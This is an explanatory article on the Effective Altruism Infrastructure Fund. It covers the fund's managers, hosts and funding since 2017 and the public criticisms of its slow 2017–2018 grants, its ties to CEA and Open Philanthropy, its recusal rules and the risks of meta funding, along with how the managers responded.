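# Criticisms of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and how its managers answered them

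## What the fund does, who has run it and who pays for it

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pools donations and grants them to projects that build up effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people's money and careers can do the most good. It is part of EA Funds, a platform launched in February 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. For most of its history, the platform had three other funds, which paid for direct work on animal welfare, global health and development, and the long-term future. In August 2026, EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing and opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

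### Meta funding

People in the movement call this kind of giving "meta" funding. It pays for work such as recruiting, advising, fundraising and community building, which should multiply other charitable work. A donor who gives $100 to a group that raises money for a bed-net charity, rather than to the charity itself, is betting that the group will bring in more than $100 that nobody would otherwise have given. The group may raise much more than that, but this is hard to check because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the group. The fund's own page, EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, gives a version of this as a reason not to donate, since some people will prefer to help others directly, "with as little ambiguity as possible".

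The grants are often quite small and concrete. In the spring of 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund gave $248,300 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, mainly so that it could take on nine research interns. It also gave $5,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism for books to hand out to people who did well in science and mathematics competitions. The managers justified the books by citing a 2020 survey of the movement, in which more than a fifth of respondents said a book had been important in getting them more involved. The grant achieves its purpose only if some competition winner reads the book, joins the movement and later does something useful. In late 2024 the fund gave $93,000 towards the salary of the first paid chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia.

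The fund made 40 grants totaling $1.4 million in 2024, according to a breakdown published by Harri Besceli, one of its managers (Besceli, 2025). Local and university groups received 26% of the money, research received 18%, and a catch-all category of services and infrastructure received 29%. Most of the rest went to podcasts, videos and other content, to fundraising for effective charities, and to community building around particular causes.

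The limits of this remit have changed over the years. In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said the fund would probably make no more grants to local groups, since CEA had a separate programme for them, but six years later groups were receiving a quarter of the money. The remit also overlapped with that of the Long-Term Future Fund on projects inspired by longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund accepted such a project if the applicant had chosen this fund over the other one, if the work was meta, or if it spanned several causes.

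These rules are loose. When the fund's leadership later set out a plan to focus on "principles-first" effective altruism, it admitted that the fund's ultimate goal had been "somewhat conceptually confused" and its spending scattered as a result. The plan favoured research that compares causes with one another, and community building that does not push any single cause.

### From donation to grant

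Donors give to the fund online, for instance through the *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* page of Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity. The fund's managers then choose which grants to make.

People seeking grants apply to EA Funds. A 2021 fundraising comment, *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more funding*, describes one round of 79 applications. The managers rejected 21 after a first look, examined the other 58 more closely, and funded 25 of those for a total of $1.2 million. Later that year the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) added assistant managers, who could interview applicants and recommend decisions, but the full managers still made the final decisions.

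The managers have no formula for deciding who gets funded. Max Daniel, one of the managers in 2021, wrote after a grant round that year that a reasonable strategy might have funded a few more projects, or fewer than five. A few weeks later, a colleague answering questions in public could not define a minimum standard, and mostly kept in mind that the same money could have bought bed nets. Donors are therefore relying on the managers' judgement, so it matters a lot who the managers are.

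The managers only recommend grants. The host charity then does the due diligence and legal checks, and pays the grants. That charity is now CEA, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, written in April 2025 by the project lead of EA Funds and CEA's chief executive and chief of staff. Before the merger, the host was Effective Ventures, the legal entity that housed both projects.

These checks can affect which grants the managers consider. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described shaping "what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took CEA a disproportionate amount of time and exposed it to legal or reputational risk. The manager thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but did not want to keep making it. The Infrastructure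 Fund also pays individuals (one researcher received $59,000 for six months' work in late 2024), so its managers may well face the same constraints.

### Managers and hosts since 2017

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | CEA launches the fund as the EA Community Fund, with Nick Beckstead as sole manager |
| October 2018 | A team chaired by Luke Ding takes over and renames it the EA Meta Fund |
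| 2020 | EA Funds separates from CEA; both remain projects of the same legal entity |
| March 2021 | A new team takes over; the fund now has its present name |
| Mid-2021 to August 2023 | Max Daniel chairs the fund |
| July 2025 | EA Funds merges back into CEA |
| April 2026 | EA Funds starts looking for a full-time Head of the fund |

Beckstead, who also worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, resigned as manager in 2018 but stayed on as an adviser. Luke Ding, one of the movement's first major donors, succeeded him as chair of a new team whose other members were Denise Melchin, Matt Wage, Alex Foster and Tara Mac Aulay. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hoped that a larger team would spend more time on each grant, find projects through wider networks and publish fuller write-ups. Within a year, CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) announced that Mac Aulay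 was leaving for a startup and that Peter McIntyre was joining from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

In early 2021, EA Funds made a more thorough change, appointing three managers who were new to the fund: Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris and Michelle Hutchinson. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, became interim chair. The appointment process was private and ran from December to February.

The hosts are easy to confuse because the legal entity now called Effective Ventures was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2022, so EA Funds was formally part of "CEA" for two years after the separation. Caleb and colleagues, none of whom was involved at the time, understood that the two projects had separated so that each could have a narrower focus. They reunited because Effective Ventures was winding down and EA Funds looked fragile on its own. It handled more than $10 million a year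 across several countries with two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. The merged organisation was due to leave Effective Ventures on the day of the merger, 1 July 2025, but the departure was delayed and the merger went ahead inside Effective Ventures. In February 2026, CEA hoped to become independent by the middle of the year (Zach and Oscar, 2026).

### Who pays

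Donations to the fund pay for its grants, and EA Funds may not spend them on anything else. The merger terms also rule out grants to cover CEA's running costs, though the fund may support the kinds of groups that CEA supports through other programmes.

EA Funds has relied on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism projects, to cover the additional costs of staff, lawyers and software. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since the merger, its support has reached EA Funds through CEA's budget. CEA spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, of which only $1.3 million went to EA Funds and an Oxford office building combined. That figure covers each of them only for the part of the year after CEA took it over.

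Open Philanthropy also used to pay for grants. After earlier support in February 2022, it recommended $4,929,000 for the Infrastructure Fund to pass on to others, more than the fund expected to give away in 2024 and 2025 combined. The two organisations distanced themselves from each other in 2023 to make the movement's funding more diverse, and by the time of the merger Open Philanthropy no longer paid for any of the platform's grants.

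### Size and staff today

The latest full figures are Besceli's, from November 2025. By then the fund had made 34 grants worth $2.4 million that year and had $1.3 million left. Besceli expected it to give another $0.4 million by the end of December, which would bring the year's total to $2.8 million and leave $0.9 million. The fund would need to raise $1.9 million to give as much again in 2026. It is unclear whether it did, because its page still showed no total for 2026 in mid-November.

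By those figures, giving doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the fund is well below its earlier size. In 2021 it expected to award more than $5 million, over 2.7 times the 2020 figure.

The fund also lacks a leader. In November 2025 its managers were Besceli and Jamie Harris. In February 2026 Zach and Oscar described it as being in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire a full-time chair. The search opened in April. Loic Watine, who had become director of EA Funds in January, argued that part-time managers bring useful expertise but cannot also develop a strategy, win donors' trust, seek out projects and explain decisions. The plan follows the example of the Animal Welfare Fund, which raised about $3 million a year before it got a full-time chair and about $10 million a year afterward. The new Head of the Infrastructure Fund will also run CEA's Community Building Grants, a separate fund for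 local and national groups.

The post still appears to be vacant. EA Funds extended the first deadline from 22 April to 3 May. In July the movement's *Opportunities Board* listed the job again, with a deadline of 11 August. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund* advertisement was still up on an Irish job site on 23 November 2026, inviting applications on a rolling basis. Job sites can be slow to take down old notices, so the advertisement doesn't prove that the post is vacant, but there is no public sign of an appointment. For now, the part-time managers, whom Watine said EA Funds would keep, presumably make the decisions, and every grant still has to pass CEA's review.

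### Why the fund draws public criticism

The Infrastructure Fund has had critics since its first year, though few grantmakers that give away less than $3 million a year have any. Part of the reason is that it has to satisfy many individual donors rather than a single rich backer. These donors give without knowing where their money will go and reasonably want to hear why it went where it did. The managers in 2021 disagreed a little about how much they owed donors. Hutchinson thought most donors should be able to make at least some sense of every grant, while Daniel thought it was enough if a clear majority endorsed the way the managers decide.

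Donors, managers and grantees also belong to one community, and a person can give to the fund one year and apply to it the next. To outsiders this can look like a closed circle. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes that complaint about the whole movement, though it bases it on Coefficient Giving's far larger spending. The Infrastructure Fund's stated purpose is to build the community, so it will inevitably pay community members, and the issue is how well it chooses among them.

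The arguments take place publicly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which CEA also runs. Managers answer there under their own names, often quickly and with little polish. When someone asked in June 2021 how to divide the credit for a typical grant, the reply began "Making up some random numbers" and gave 75% to the grantee, 10% to the grantmakers and 8% to the donors. Managers sometimes concede a point. In 2018 a commenter objected that the Animal Welfare Fund had let an outside charity evaluator fill two seats on its committee. Its chair, Lewis Bollard, first defended the choice, then wrote later in the thread that delegating the seats had been a mistake.

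## Slow grants and an absent manager, 2017 to 2018

The first big dispute was about how little the fund gave away. Between its launch in February 2017 and July 2018, the Infrastructure Fund, then called the EA Community Fund, made only one grant, of $83,264 to EA Sweden, a community-building group. Nick Beckstead, the fund's only manager, explained the choice in a few lines in EA Funds' *December 2017* (2017). He and the philosopher Will MacAskill had discussed some applications that narrowly missed out on money from EA Grants, a separate CEA programme for small projects, and MacAskill recommended this one.

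Two of the platform's other funds had moved faster. *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, an early report to donors, describes how the manager of the global development fund allocated all of its money at once and how Lewis Bollard recommended splitting the animal welfare fund's first $180,000 among nine groups.

### Money sitting in cash

In January 2018 Henry Stanley, who had donated through the platform, posted the unspent balances of all four funds, totaling about $1.1 million, in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*. He repeated the figures in April, along with the share of each fund's donations that was unspent.

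| Fund | Unspent | Share of all money received |
|---|---|---|
| Global development | $497,957 | 49% |
| Long-term future | $348,167 | 95% |
| Infrastructure | $206,271 | 71% |
| Animal welfare | $75,109 | 18% |

The Swedish grant accounts for the other 29% of the Infrastructure Fund's money. When Stanley asked CEA about the delays, CEA replied that managers had "a great deal of discretion" over timing and tended to make large, infrequent grants. There was no schedule, and the money was held in cash. Elie Hassenfeld, who managed the global development fund, said in the discussion that he would probably pay out about four times a year, but Beckstead did not reply there.

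In April Stanley estimated the cost of the delay. Effective altruism organisations had reported an average discount rate on donations of 12% a year, meaning they valued $100 now as much as $112 a year later. At that rate, a fund that held $206,271 for a year would have to grant about $24,750 extra to leave its grantees no worse off. Treasury bills were yielding about 1.7%, so investing the money in them would have earned about $3,500, a seventh of that cost. Stanley wanted CEA both to invest idle money and to pay it out every three months, but by these figures paying it out mattered much more.

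The estimate is very sensitive to the 12%, which is an average weighted by the size of each organisation. It comes from 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), a survey of the movement's leaders. The 17 answers ranged from 3% to 44%, with a median of 14%. At 3%, a year's delay would have cost about $6,200, and Treasury bills would have covered more than half of it. At 44%, it would have cost about $90,800.

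80,000 Hours warned that many people had probably answered its difficult questions quickly, without serious analysis. It asked again in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) and got a median discount rate of 16% and a mean of 28%, but had "very low confidence" in the results. One problem is that an organisation about to run out of money will report a very high discount rate, which is only relevant to other donors if rescuing that organisation is among the best uses of their money. Stanley also found 12% surprisingly high, given how much Open Philanthropy was giving.

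The right rate depends on who would have received the money. In the 2017 survey, the highest rates came from early-stage projects that could run out of cash. Beckstead eventually gave most of the money to established organisations that he said were no longer very short of it, so the wait probably did them little harm. The delay mattered mainly if the fund should have been backing new projects, and people soon began to argue about that too.

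The balance Stanley used was probably too low, though. The April figures are identical to January's, and CEA later admitted that the balances it published in this period were often out of date. By the summer the fund had more than $500,000 to give away, and 12% of that is over $60,000.

The case for investing the money was weaker. When CEA's supporters and critics discussed the idea later that year, one commenter estimated that $2 million in shares might earn $40,000 to $140,000 a year and take perhaps a week of staff time. Another expected the setup alone to take someone several months, and pointed out that CEA would have to explain any losses to donors. CEA had briefly looked into investing and put it off. That seems reasonable for this fund, since $3,500 a year would not pay for much staff time.

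### Beckstead's April plan

Beckstead wrote to donors in April 2018 that he was a few months behind a schedule he had never made public. He planned to recommend grants that would use up all the money by 1 July, and expected to make grants about once a year after that.

He also lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from small projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, and would rarely consider them without a strong recommendation from someone he trusted. He worried that a badly chosen project, besides wasting money, might represent the movement's ideas poorly, or carry on after failing and keep a better project from taking its place. He expected to support mostly organisations he already knew and had funded before.

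Beckstead sent small projects to EA Grants instead, which would have been sensible if EA Grants had been open. In *Mistakes we've made*, a public list last updated in 2024, CEA admits that several times in 2018 it announced a date for a new EA Grants round and then did not open one. It adds that this misled people about whether the movement needed other sources of funding. A small project that followed Beckstead's advice could therefore be unable to get a grant from either source.

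CEA was also slow to communicate. In April, Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds there, replied to Stanley that many of the criticisms seemed valid. He said CEA expected to publish more detail within a couple of weeks, but it published nothing until August.

### Gaensbauer's post and the replies

By 22 July Beckstead's deadline had passed with no announcement, and Evan Gaensbauer, a community member who did not donate to the funds, lost patience. His post, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, covered only the two funds that Beckstead ran, whereas Stanley had written about all four. Each of Beckstead's funds had made one grant. The Infrastructure Fund now held almost $600,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund more than $1 million. Over the same spring, Hassenfeld had paid out $1.5 million and Bollard $750,000.

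Gaensbauer also accused CEA of misdescribing the funds. On the Infrastructure Fund's web page, CEA had listed a preference for established organisations as a reason not to donate, because the manager had a record of funding newer ones and was likely to continue. In his April update, Beckstead said nearly the opposite. Gaensbauer asked CEA for a new plan and more managers, and urged people to stop giving to both funds until something changed.

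One part of the post was unfair. Beckstead had promised to spend the existing money by July 2018, and he mentioned 2019 when discussing the timing of the following year's grants. Gaensbauer took this to mean that most of the money would go unspent for almost two years.

Beckstead answered the next day. He wrote that he had just recommended grants that would use up all the available money, and that this had become more urgent after an influx of cryptocurrency donations. He said he had made so few grants because he could make most of the ones he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where he worked and which had much more money available. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find someone qualified.

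In a second reply about the web page, on 2 August, he wrote that how much would go to new organisations had been an open question at the start. Since then he had found fewer of them that he wanted to fund, and EA Grants had started. He thought the natural reading of the page was that donors were giving him money to regrant at his discretion. But he regretted the wording about newer organisations, and said that "may" would have been better than "likely".

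Gaensbauer accepted this, apologised for commenters who had accused Beckstead of bad faith, and blamed CEA for never correcting the description. CEA supports Gaensbauer on the main point in its list of mistakes, where it writes that funding small, new projects "was originally one of the functions we hoped EA Funds would provide". The donors who expected this had therefore understood CEA correctly, whatever Beckstead had intended.

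### Was the Open Philanthropy job a strength or a problem?

Some donors had chosen the fund because of Beckstead's job. One of them, a former CEA employee, wrote that Beckstead worked full time on judging which organisations would do the most good over the long run and how much money they needed, and that he could test his views on well-informed colleagues. The donor was grateful to leave the decision to him and hoped any successor would have similar qualities.

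Another commenter thought Beckstead's job at Open Philanthropy made the fund pointless. Since the funds began, he had investigated much larger Open Philanthropy grants in the same areas, including $2.7 million to CEA itself. Open Philanthropy was also spending less than its budget. If its staff could already fund nearly everything they liked, giving the same people more money would change very little. The commenter had already warned when the platform launched that the funds seemed to put money "on the wrong side of a bottleneck".

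Bollard is a counterexample, since he also worked at Open Philanthropy and still found plenty to fund. One commenter guessed that Bollard often wanted to make grants that Open Philanthropy would not, while Beckstead could usually get it to approve his. This fits Beckstead's own explanation.

The overlap was harder to see in 2017. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed that year rated a donation to the Infrastructure Fund as about ten times as valuable as one to the Animal Welfare Fund. 80,000 Hours suggested that Beckstead's grants might look especially valuable because he had less other money for his causes than the other managers had for theirs. Open Philanthropy's giving in those areas then grew faster than he expected. In the 2018 survey, which most respondents answered in June, leaders still rated the fund highly, but one respondent wanted an alternative run by someone with "more bandwidth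 than Nick Beckstead" and thought $600 given to such a fund would do as much good as $1,000 given to the existing one.

### The last round

The grants appeared on the EA Funds website by 30 July. According to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), the Infrastructure Fund gave away $526,000:

| Grantee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | $393,939 |
| 80,000 Hours | $75,818 |
| CEA | $56,061 |

Three quarters of the money went to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit to donating part of what they make from selling their companies. Beckstead used the same short text to explain these grants and $917,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. He suggested that the organisations spend the money on saving their employees' time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He reasoned that they were much less short of funds than before, and that this spending would better reflect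 what their staff's time was worth. They could also raise salaries or use the money for something else. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers.

Beckstead referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his views on the individual organisations. The Infrastructure Fund's version lacked links to two of them until a reader pointed this out.

Gaensbauer posted a comment from an anonymous critic, who wondered whether the explanation was "a joke or a calculated insult to the EA community". The critic said it looked like three minutes' work by someone who had only heard of the best-known organisations. Another commenter doubted that groups that already had enough money could use extra funding better than new groups could. They also argued that anyone too busy to evaluate applications shouldn't be running the fund, and could in any case have paid someone to help.

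Gaensbauer was milder, and defended better pay and benefits for charity staff. But Gaensbauer wrote that donors would have guessed these organisations by themselves, and that the point of the fund was to find ones they wouldn't. On this view, donors had mostly lost time, because they could have given to the same organisations a year earlier.

That seems about right. Higher pay or help with childcare can be a good use of money, especially for organisations that struggle to hire. But Beckstead's explanation gave donors no reason to think they had gained anything by giving through him. He named no opportunity that Open Philanthropy had missed. Beyond the rough rule about staff numbers, he also didn't say why Founders Pledge should get five times as much as 80,000 Hours.

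A narrower argument concerned universities, which Beckstead had excluded because their rules make it hard to spend money on saving time. One critic objected that a grant could pay for someone else to take over a researcher's teaching. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, replied that Oxford could not pay for employees' childcare directly or raise their salaries to cover it. Both were probably right, since the rules barred Beckstead's own examples but he could have considered other ways to free up researchers' time.

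One reader also noticed that the two funds had paid out 10 to 15% less than CEA had reported them holding in March. CEA explained that the March figures included money it expected but had not received. Some people had entered large donations to test the website and never paid them.

### Resignation and a new schedule

In August CEA announced that Beckstead was stepping down from both funds. He wrote in CEA's *EA Funds* (2018) that the original idea was for him to make grants he couldn't make through Open Philanthropy, without spending much extra time. There turned out to be few of these, and though he could have looked for more, he thought his time was better spent at Open Philanthropy. He recommended successors who could not make most of their grants by other means, and who would have more reason to give the fund their attention.

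Beckstead told CEA in April that he was interested in leaving, and CEA started looking for successors in late May. Yet when he answered Gaensbauer on 23 July, he described a new manager only as a possibility under consideration, and said he had no plans to change how often he made grants. He may have been waiting until CEA had found someone, but donors deciding whether to keep giving would have wanted to know.

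CEA also admitted that it had moved staff from EA Funds to other projects early in 2018, and it regretted not saying so. It said it had been too optimistic in assuming that fund managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would easily find excellent grants that their employers were reluctant to make. This had not always happened. CEA now thought that donors who knew the community well might do better by choosing for themselves, for instance by backing an early project run by someone they knew.

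CEA expected new managers to make grants about twice a year or more, but it still opposed a fixed schedule because it thought a good grant made later was likely to be better than a rushed one. This is a fair argument for waiting when a manager is looking for a better grant, but Beckstead had waited mainly because he was busy elsewhere.

By October the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had changed its position. When it announced the team under Luke Ding, it committed most of the funds, including this one, to making grants in November, February and June, and said it expected to hold at least two rounds a year. A commenter said CEA should acknowledge that the community had foreseen these problems long before. CEA replied that feedback from donors and the community had inspired the changes "to a large degree".

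### Which complaints this settled

Grants sped up under the new team. It gave $129,000 to eight organisations at the end of November (EA Funds, *November 2018*, 2018) and $512,000 to ten in the next round (EA Funds, *March 2019*, 2019). The second payment came on 8 March, slightly after the February date, but the team gave away more in its first two rounds than Beckstead had since the launch.

The new team, which had renamed the fund the EA Meta Fund, also considered small projects and invited applications from any organisation or individual. Its first round included $10,000 for Let's Fund, a new crowdfunding project, and $5,000 for a volunteer panel that handled complaints in Berkeley's effective altruism community. It also gave $14,000 to the Global Priorities Institute, the kind of university body that Beckstead had excluded. According to EA Funds, the managers were concentrating on early-stage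 organisations by November 2019. They gave $180,000 of that round's $330,000 to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start new charities.

The new team kept funding the three organisations that had received all of Beckstead's last round, giving them 59% of its first. But the managers now argued for each grant. For 80,000 Hours alone, they listed ten points in favour, including its growth, its plans for the money and how many extra people a new adviser could see. They did not tell donors their reservations about the grants.

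CEA's bookkeeping took longer to fix. CEA started showing each fund's balance on the website in 2018, but the figures were still sometimes wrong in 2019, because it entered grants in its accounts some time after the managers announced them. More frequent grants made the idle cash less of a problem, whether or not anyone invested it.

In August 2018 CEA was still calling the platform very successful "to a large extent". Its fullest answer to the complaint about how it had advertised the funds came much later, in its list of mistakes. There CEA concedes that in 2017 and 2018 it presented EA Funds more favourably than was justified, lowered its bar for success after the fact and played down criticism from the community. It also gives a plausible underlying cause, which is that it had too many projects for its size and went through five leaders between 2016 and 2019. None of this explains why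 nobody corrected the web page once Beckstead's plans had become clear.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the critics. CEA said in August that it had already been working on the same problems, but Kerry Vaughan, who worked at CEA at the time, wrote in 2021 that the problem would have taken much longer to address without Gaensbauer's post. The search for Beckstead's successors began two months before the post, so the post can't have caused his resignation. Stanley's first complaint came before the search and could have contributed. The critics are more likely to have influenced the fixed schedule, because CEA was still arguing against one after Gaensbauer's post and adopted it within about two months.

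## Ties to grantees and to the largest funder

Luke Ding's team gave money away faster than Beckstead had, but much of it still went to organisations close to CEA. That winter a commenter on CEA's August 2018 post complained that 22% of the money paid out by the platform's four funds ($1,655,264 of $7,372,728) had gone to "CEA affiliate organisations". The commenter named 80,000 Hours and EA Sweden as examples and asked for clearer explanations of such grants.

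The figure is wrong as a total for affiliates. It exactly equals the $738,264 the Infrastructure Fund had granted by the end of November 2018 plus the $917,000 the Long-Term Future Fund granted in its July 2018 round. The commenter apparently counted every recipient of that money as affiliated with CEA, including Founders Pledge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent AI safety group that received $488,994.

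A stricter count would cover only CEA and 80,000 Hours, which was then legally part of CEA. By EA Funds' figures, the two received $385,866 from Beckstead's funds in July 2018 and another $60,000 from the Infrastructure Fund in November. If the other two funds gave them nothing, that comes to about 6% of the platform's total. For the Infrastructure Fund alone, the complaint was if anything too mild, since CEA and 80,000 Hours received 25% of its July round and 26% of everything it had granted by November. Including EA Sweden would raise the second figure to 37%, but CEA did not run that national group.

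Someone who did not work directly on EA Funds replied to the commenter and mentioned the larger management teams and GiveWell's plans to research more kinds of development work, but did not answer the question about affiliates. The larger teams did meet another of the commenter's objections, that one person should not decide alone on such large sums.

### What the new team gave CEA and 80,000 Hours

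The share going to these two organisations rose after Beckstead left, at least in the rounds below.

| Round | CEA and 80,000 Hours | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 (Beckstead) | $131,879 | $526,000 | 25% |
| November 2018 | $60,000 | $129,000 | 47% |
| July 2019 | $325,000 | $466,000 | 70% |
| July 2020 | $300,000 | $838,000 | 36% |

The 2019 figure combines three amounts reported in EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019): $200,000 for 80,000 Hours, $5,000 for CEA to analyse a survey of the movement, and $120,000 for CEA's Community Building Grants, which CEA would pass on to local groups. The managers told donors that over half of the round had gone to relatively early-stage groups. This is true only if the Community Building Grants programme, then 18 months old, counts as one of them. Without it, the early-stage share falls to 27%.

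The fund's managers gave a reasonable argument for the $120,000. Local projects depend heavily on the quality of the people running them and had no common measure of success, so the managers thought a specialist team that could see all the projects together would choose better. They also sent their most promising community-building applications to CEA's programme. But this meant that a group looking for an alternative to CEA could apply to the Infrastructure Fund and still be judged by CEA.

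The team that took over in 2021 planned to fund more small and medium-sized projects "rather than established organizations", as EA Funds put it, but did not rule out grants to CEA or its sister projects. EA Funds' help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* tells donors that the fund has supported them before and may do so again. It adds that managers closely associated with an applicant are not allowed to advocate for the grant.

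### How recusal works

While CEA still ran the funds, a draft policy barred managers from proposing grants to an organisation that employed them, had employed them in the past year or had them on its board. They also had to stay out of decisions on such grants, except to argue against a grant or give colleagues neutral information.

The recusal rules mattered a lot in such a small community. Peter McIntyre ran 80,000 Hours' headhunting service when he was appointed, so he recused himself from grants to it. In the July 2020 round, Ding, Foster and colleagues (2020) reported that Ding had stayed out of the evaluation of Founders Pledge. Beckstead, by then an adviser, had stayed out of a grant to a foundation supporting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The three recusals covered $700,000 of the $838,000 that the fund gave away.

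EA Funds later drew up broader rules, which Jonas Vollmer posted in a beta version while he was running the platform. They also cover close friendships, romantic relationships and shared housing. A manager with a conflict tells the chair, leaves the discussion and does not vote, though colleagues may still ask for the manager's opinion. If nobody else can judge the application, the team tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that fails, the team may evaluate it despite the conflict, on the grounds that a conflicted evaluation is better than none.

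In practice EA Funds was more lenient. Vollmer's successor wrote that EA Funds often told managers to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion without voting. One critic of longtermist grantmaking wanted a much stricter test, under which a project would not be funded if it needed a close friend's vote.

Disclosure is probably the weakest part of the policy. Managers don't have to mention conflicts or recusals in payout reports, so donors can't tell how often they arise. The 2020 team volunteered this information, which shows that disclosure is possible.

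Recusal also cannot deal with ties between institutions. In *Bad omens in current EA governance*, a community member named Ludwig objected that Effective Ventures was paying grants to itself through EA Funds. Ludwig's example was $177,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the objection also applied to the Infrastructure Fund's grants to CEA and 80,000 Hours. Ludwig first thought the shared legal entity was a way to control the movement's strategy. After others pointed out errors, Ludwig accepted that it existed to share operations and oversight, but still wanted to break it up.

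### Can a community judge its own growth?

Managers can also share a bias without a personal conflict of interest. People who run a fund for community building generally think community building is valuable. Their grants attract more people who think so, and some of these become donors, applicants or grantmakers.

Peter Hurford's *EA risks falling into a meta trap* raised this worry in 2015, before the fund existed, warning of a movement that gets good at expanding without helping many people. Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, called this outcome unlikely because most chains of meta organisations end in some direct work. Shah was more concerned about exaggeration. People start meta organisations because they already believe in them, and their optimism compounds along the chain. If three organisations in a row each overstate their effect by 50%, the estimate at the top is more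 than three times the true figure.

Shah also showed how double counting can hide a loss. In one example, five organisations each spend $1,000 persuading the same person, who then does $2,000 worth of good. Each may correctly believe that the person would have done nothing without it, and so claim the full $2,000, although together they spent $5,000. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that he wanted a detailed case that such problems were real, rather than a list of things that could go wrong. Shah still thought most meta charities deserved more money.

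Ben Hoffman's *Effective altruism is self-recommending* made a related charge, that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy treated the money and trust people gave them as evidence of success. The Infrastructure Fund's early reports give this some support. According to EA Funds, the managers wrote in November 2018 that they had not tried to estimate CEA's impact relative to its costs, and relied on best practice, benchmarking "(and trust)". They did have figures for 80,000 Hours, but these came from the organisation's own scoring system for career changes. Someone who took a management job at a leading effective altruist organisation could count for 100 points, roughly as much as 100 extra members of Giving What We Can. A grant could therefore look very successful because it had staffed the movement, whether or not the movement was doing much good.

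Harri Besceli, who ran CEA's community grants from 2018 to 2021 and was later a manager of the Infrastructure Fund until March 2026, has since criticised those grants on similar grounds. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), Besceli wrote that the programme had mainly judged groups by whether their members later got potentially impactful jobs. Besceli now considers this a mistake because it rewarded organisers for steering people towards careers that CEA would recognise. People who share the movement's principles but doubt its usual conclusions may also seem less committed, get fewer opportunities and drift away. The fund had been sending its applicants to this programme in 2019, partly because the programme's assessments seemed thorough.

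Several commenters thought Besceli relied too much on impressions, and one cited a 2024 survey in which overall satisfaction with the community had held steady. But older members were less satisfied, which fits part of Besceli's account. CEA's head of growth replied that questions help only if someone acts on them, and that CEA needs metrics, even imperfect ones, to see whether people are acting.

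### Asking outsiders to pay

One possible check is to make projects find money elsewhere. Josh Morrison proposed this in *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* (2023), after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Morrison thought there was at least a 10% chance that community building had done more harm than good. He suggested that large funders give a time-limited "pulse" of money to institutions, which would later have to survive on other funds by appealing to people with less of a stake in the movement.

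The Infrastructure Fund had already made a few grants of this kind. In 2019 it gave $40,000 to a careers network for British civil servants, which hoped a government department would take over its funding if it proved useful. In 2020 it gave $13,000 for policy workshops in the Netherlands, whose organisers planned to charge attendees later.

The other funder does need to be independent of the fund, though. In 2018 the managers expected Open Philanthropy to cap its support for 80,000 Hours at 50 to 66% of what 80,000 Hours raised. The Infrastructure Fund supplied some of the rest, and the managers counted the effective matching in the grant's favour. Two funders with overlapping staff and similar views were therefore each giving partly because the other was.

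The test would also work badly for some good projects. A civil service department can tell whether a careers network helps its staff, but it has little reason to pay for research comparing animal welfare with pandemic prevention. Outsiders may also prefer what appeals to them most over what does the most good. The managers' local knowledge is an advantage with small projects, which often have no results yet, so someone has to judge the founders. The pulse approach therefore seems most useful for services with an obvious outside customer, and less useful for local groups and research.

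### A longtermist team and a fund for everyone

All of the managers appointed in 2021 had strong ties to longtermism, and a commenter asked whether they would treat other causes fairly. Vollmer agreed that the fund needed a wider range of views. He said that EA Funds had received far more strong applications from longtermists, but had approached some people with other priorities. It aimed to appoint some of them permanently, though it would still choose mostly on performance in the hiring process. In the meantime, Ben Kuhn, who worked on nearer-term problems, had joined as a guest manager for the first round.

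The argument resumed when that round included a grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One donor said such grants made them slightly less likely to give to the fund. The director of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that the fund had supported, feared it could become a second Long-Term Future Fund, though he saw no sign of this yet. He asked whether the managers would spend their last $100,000 on a project only they could fund or on a better one that another fund could also support. He thought choosing the second would break donors' trust.

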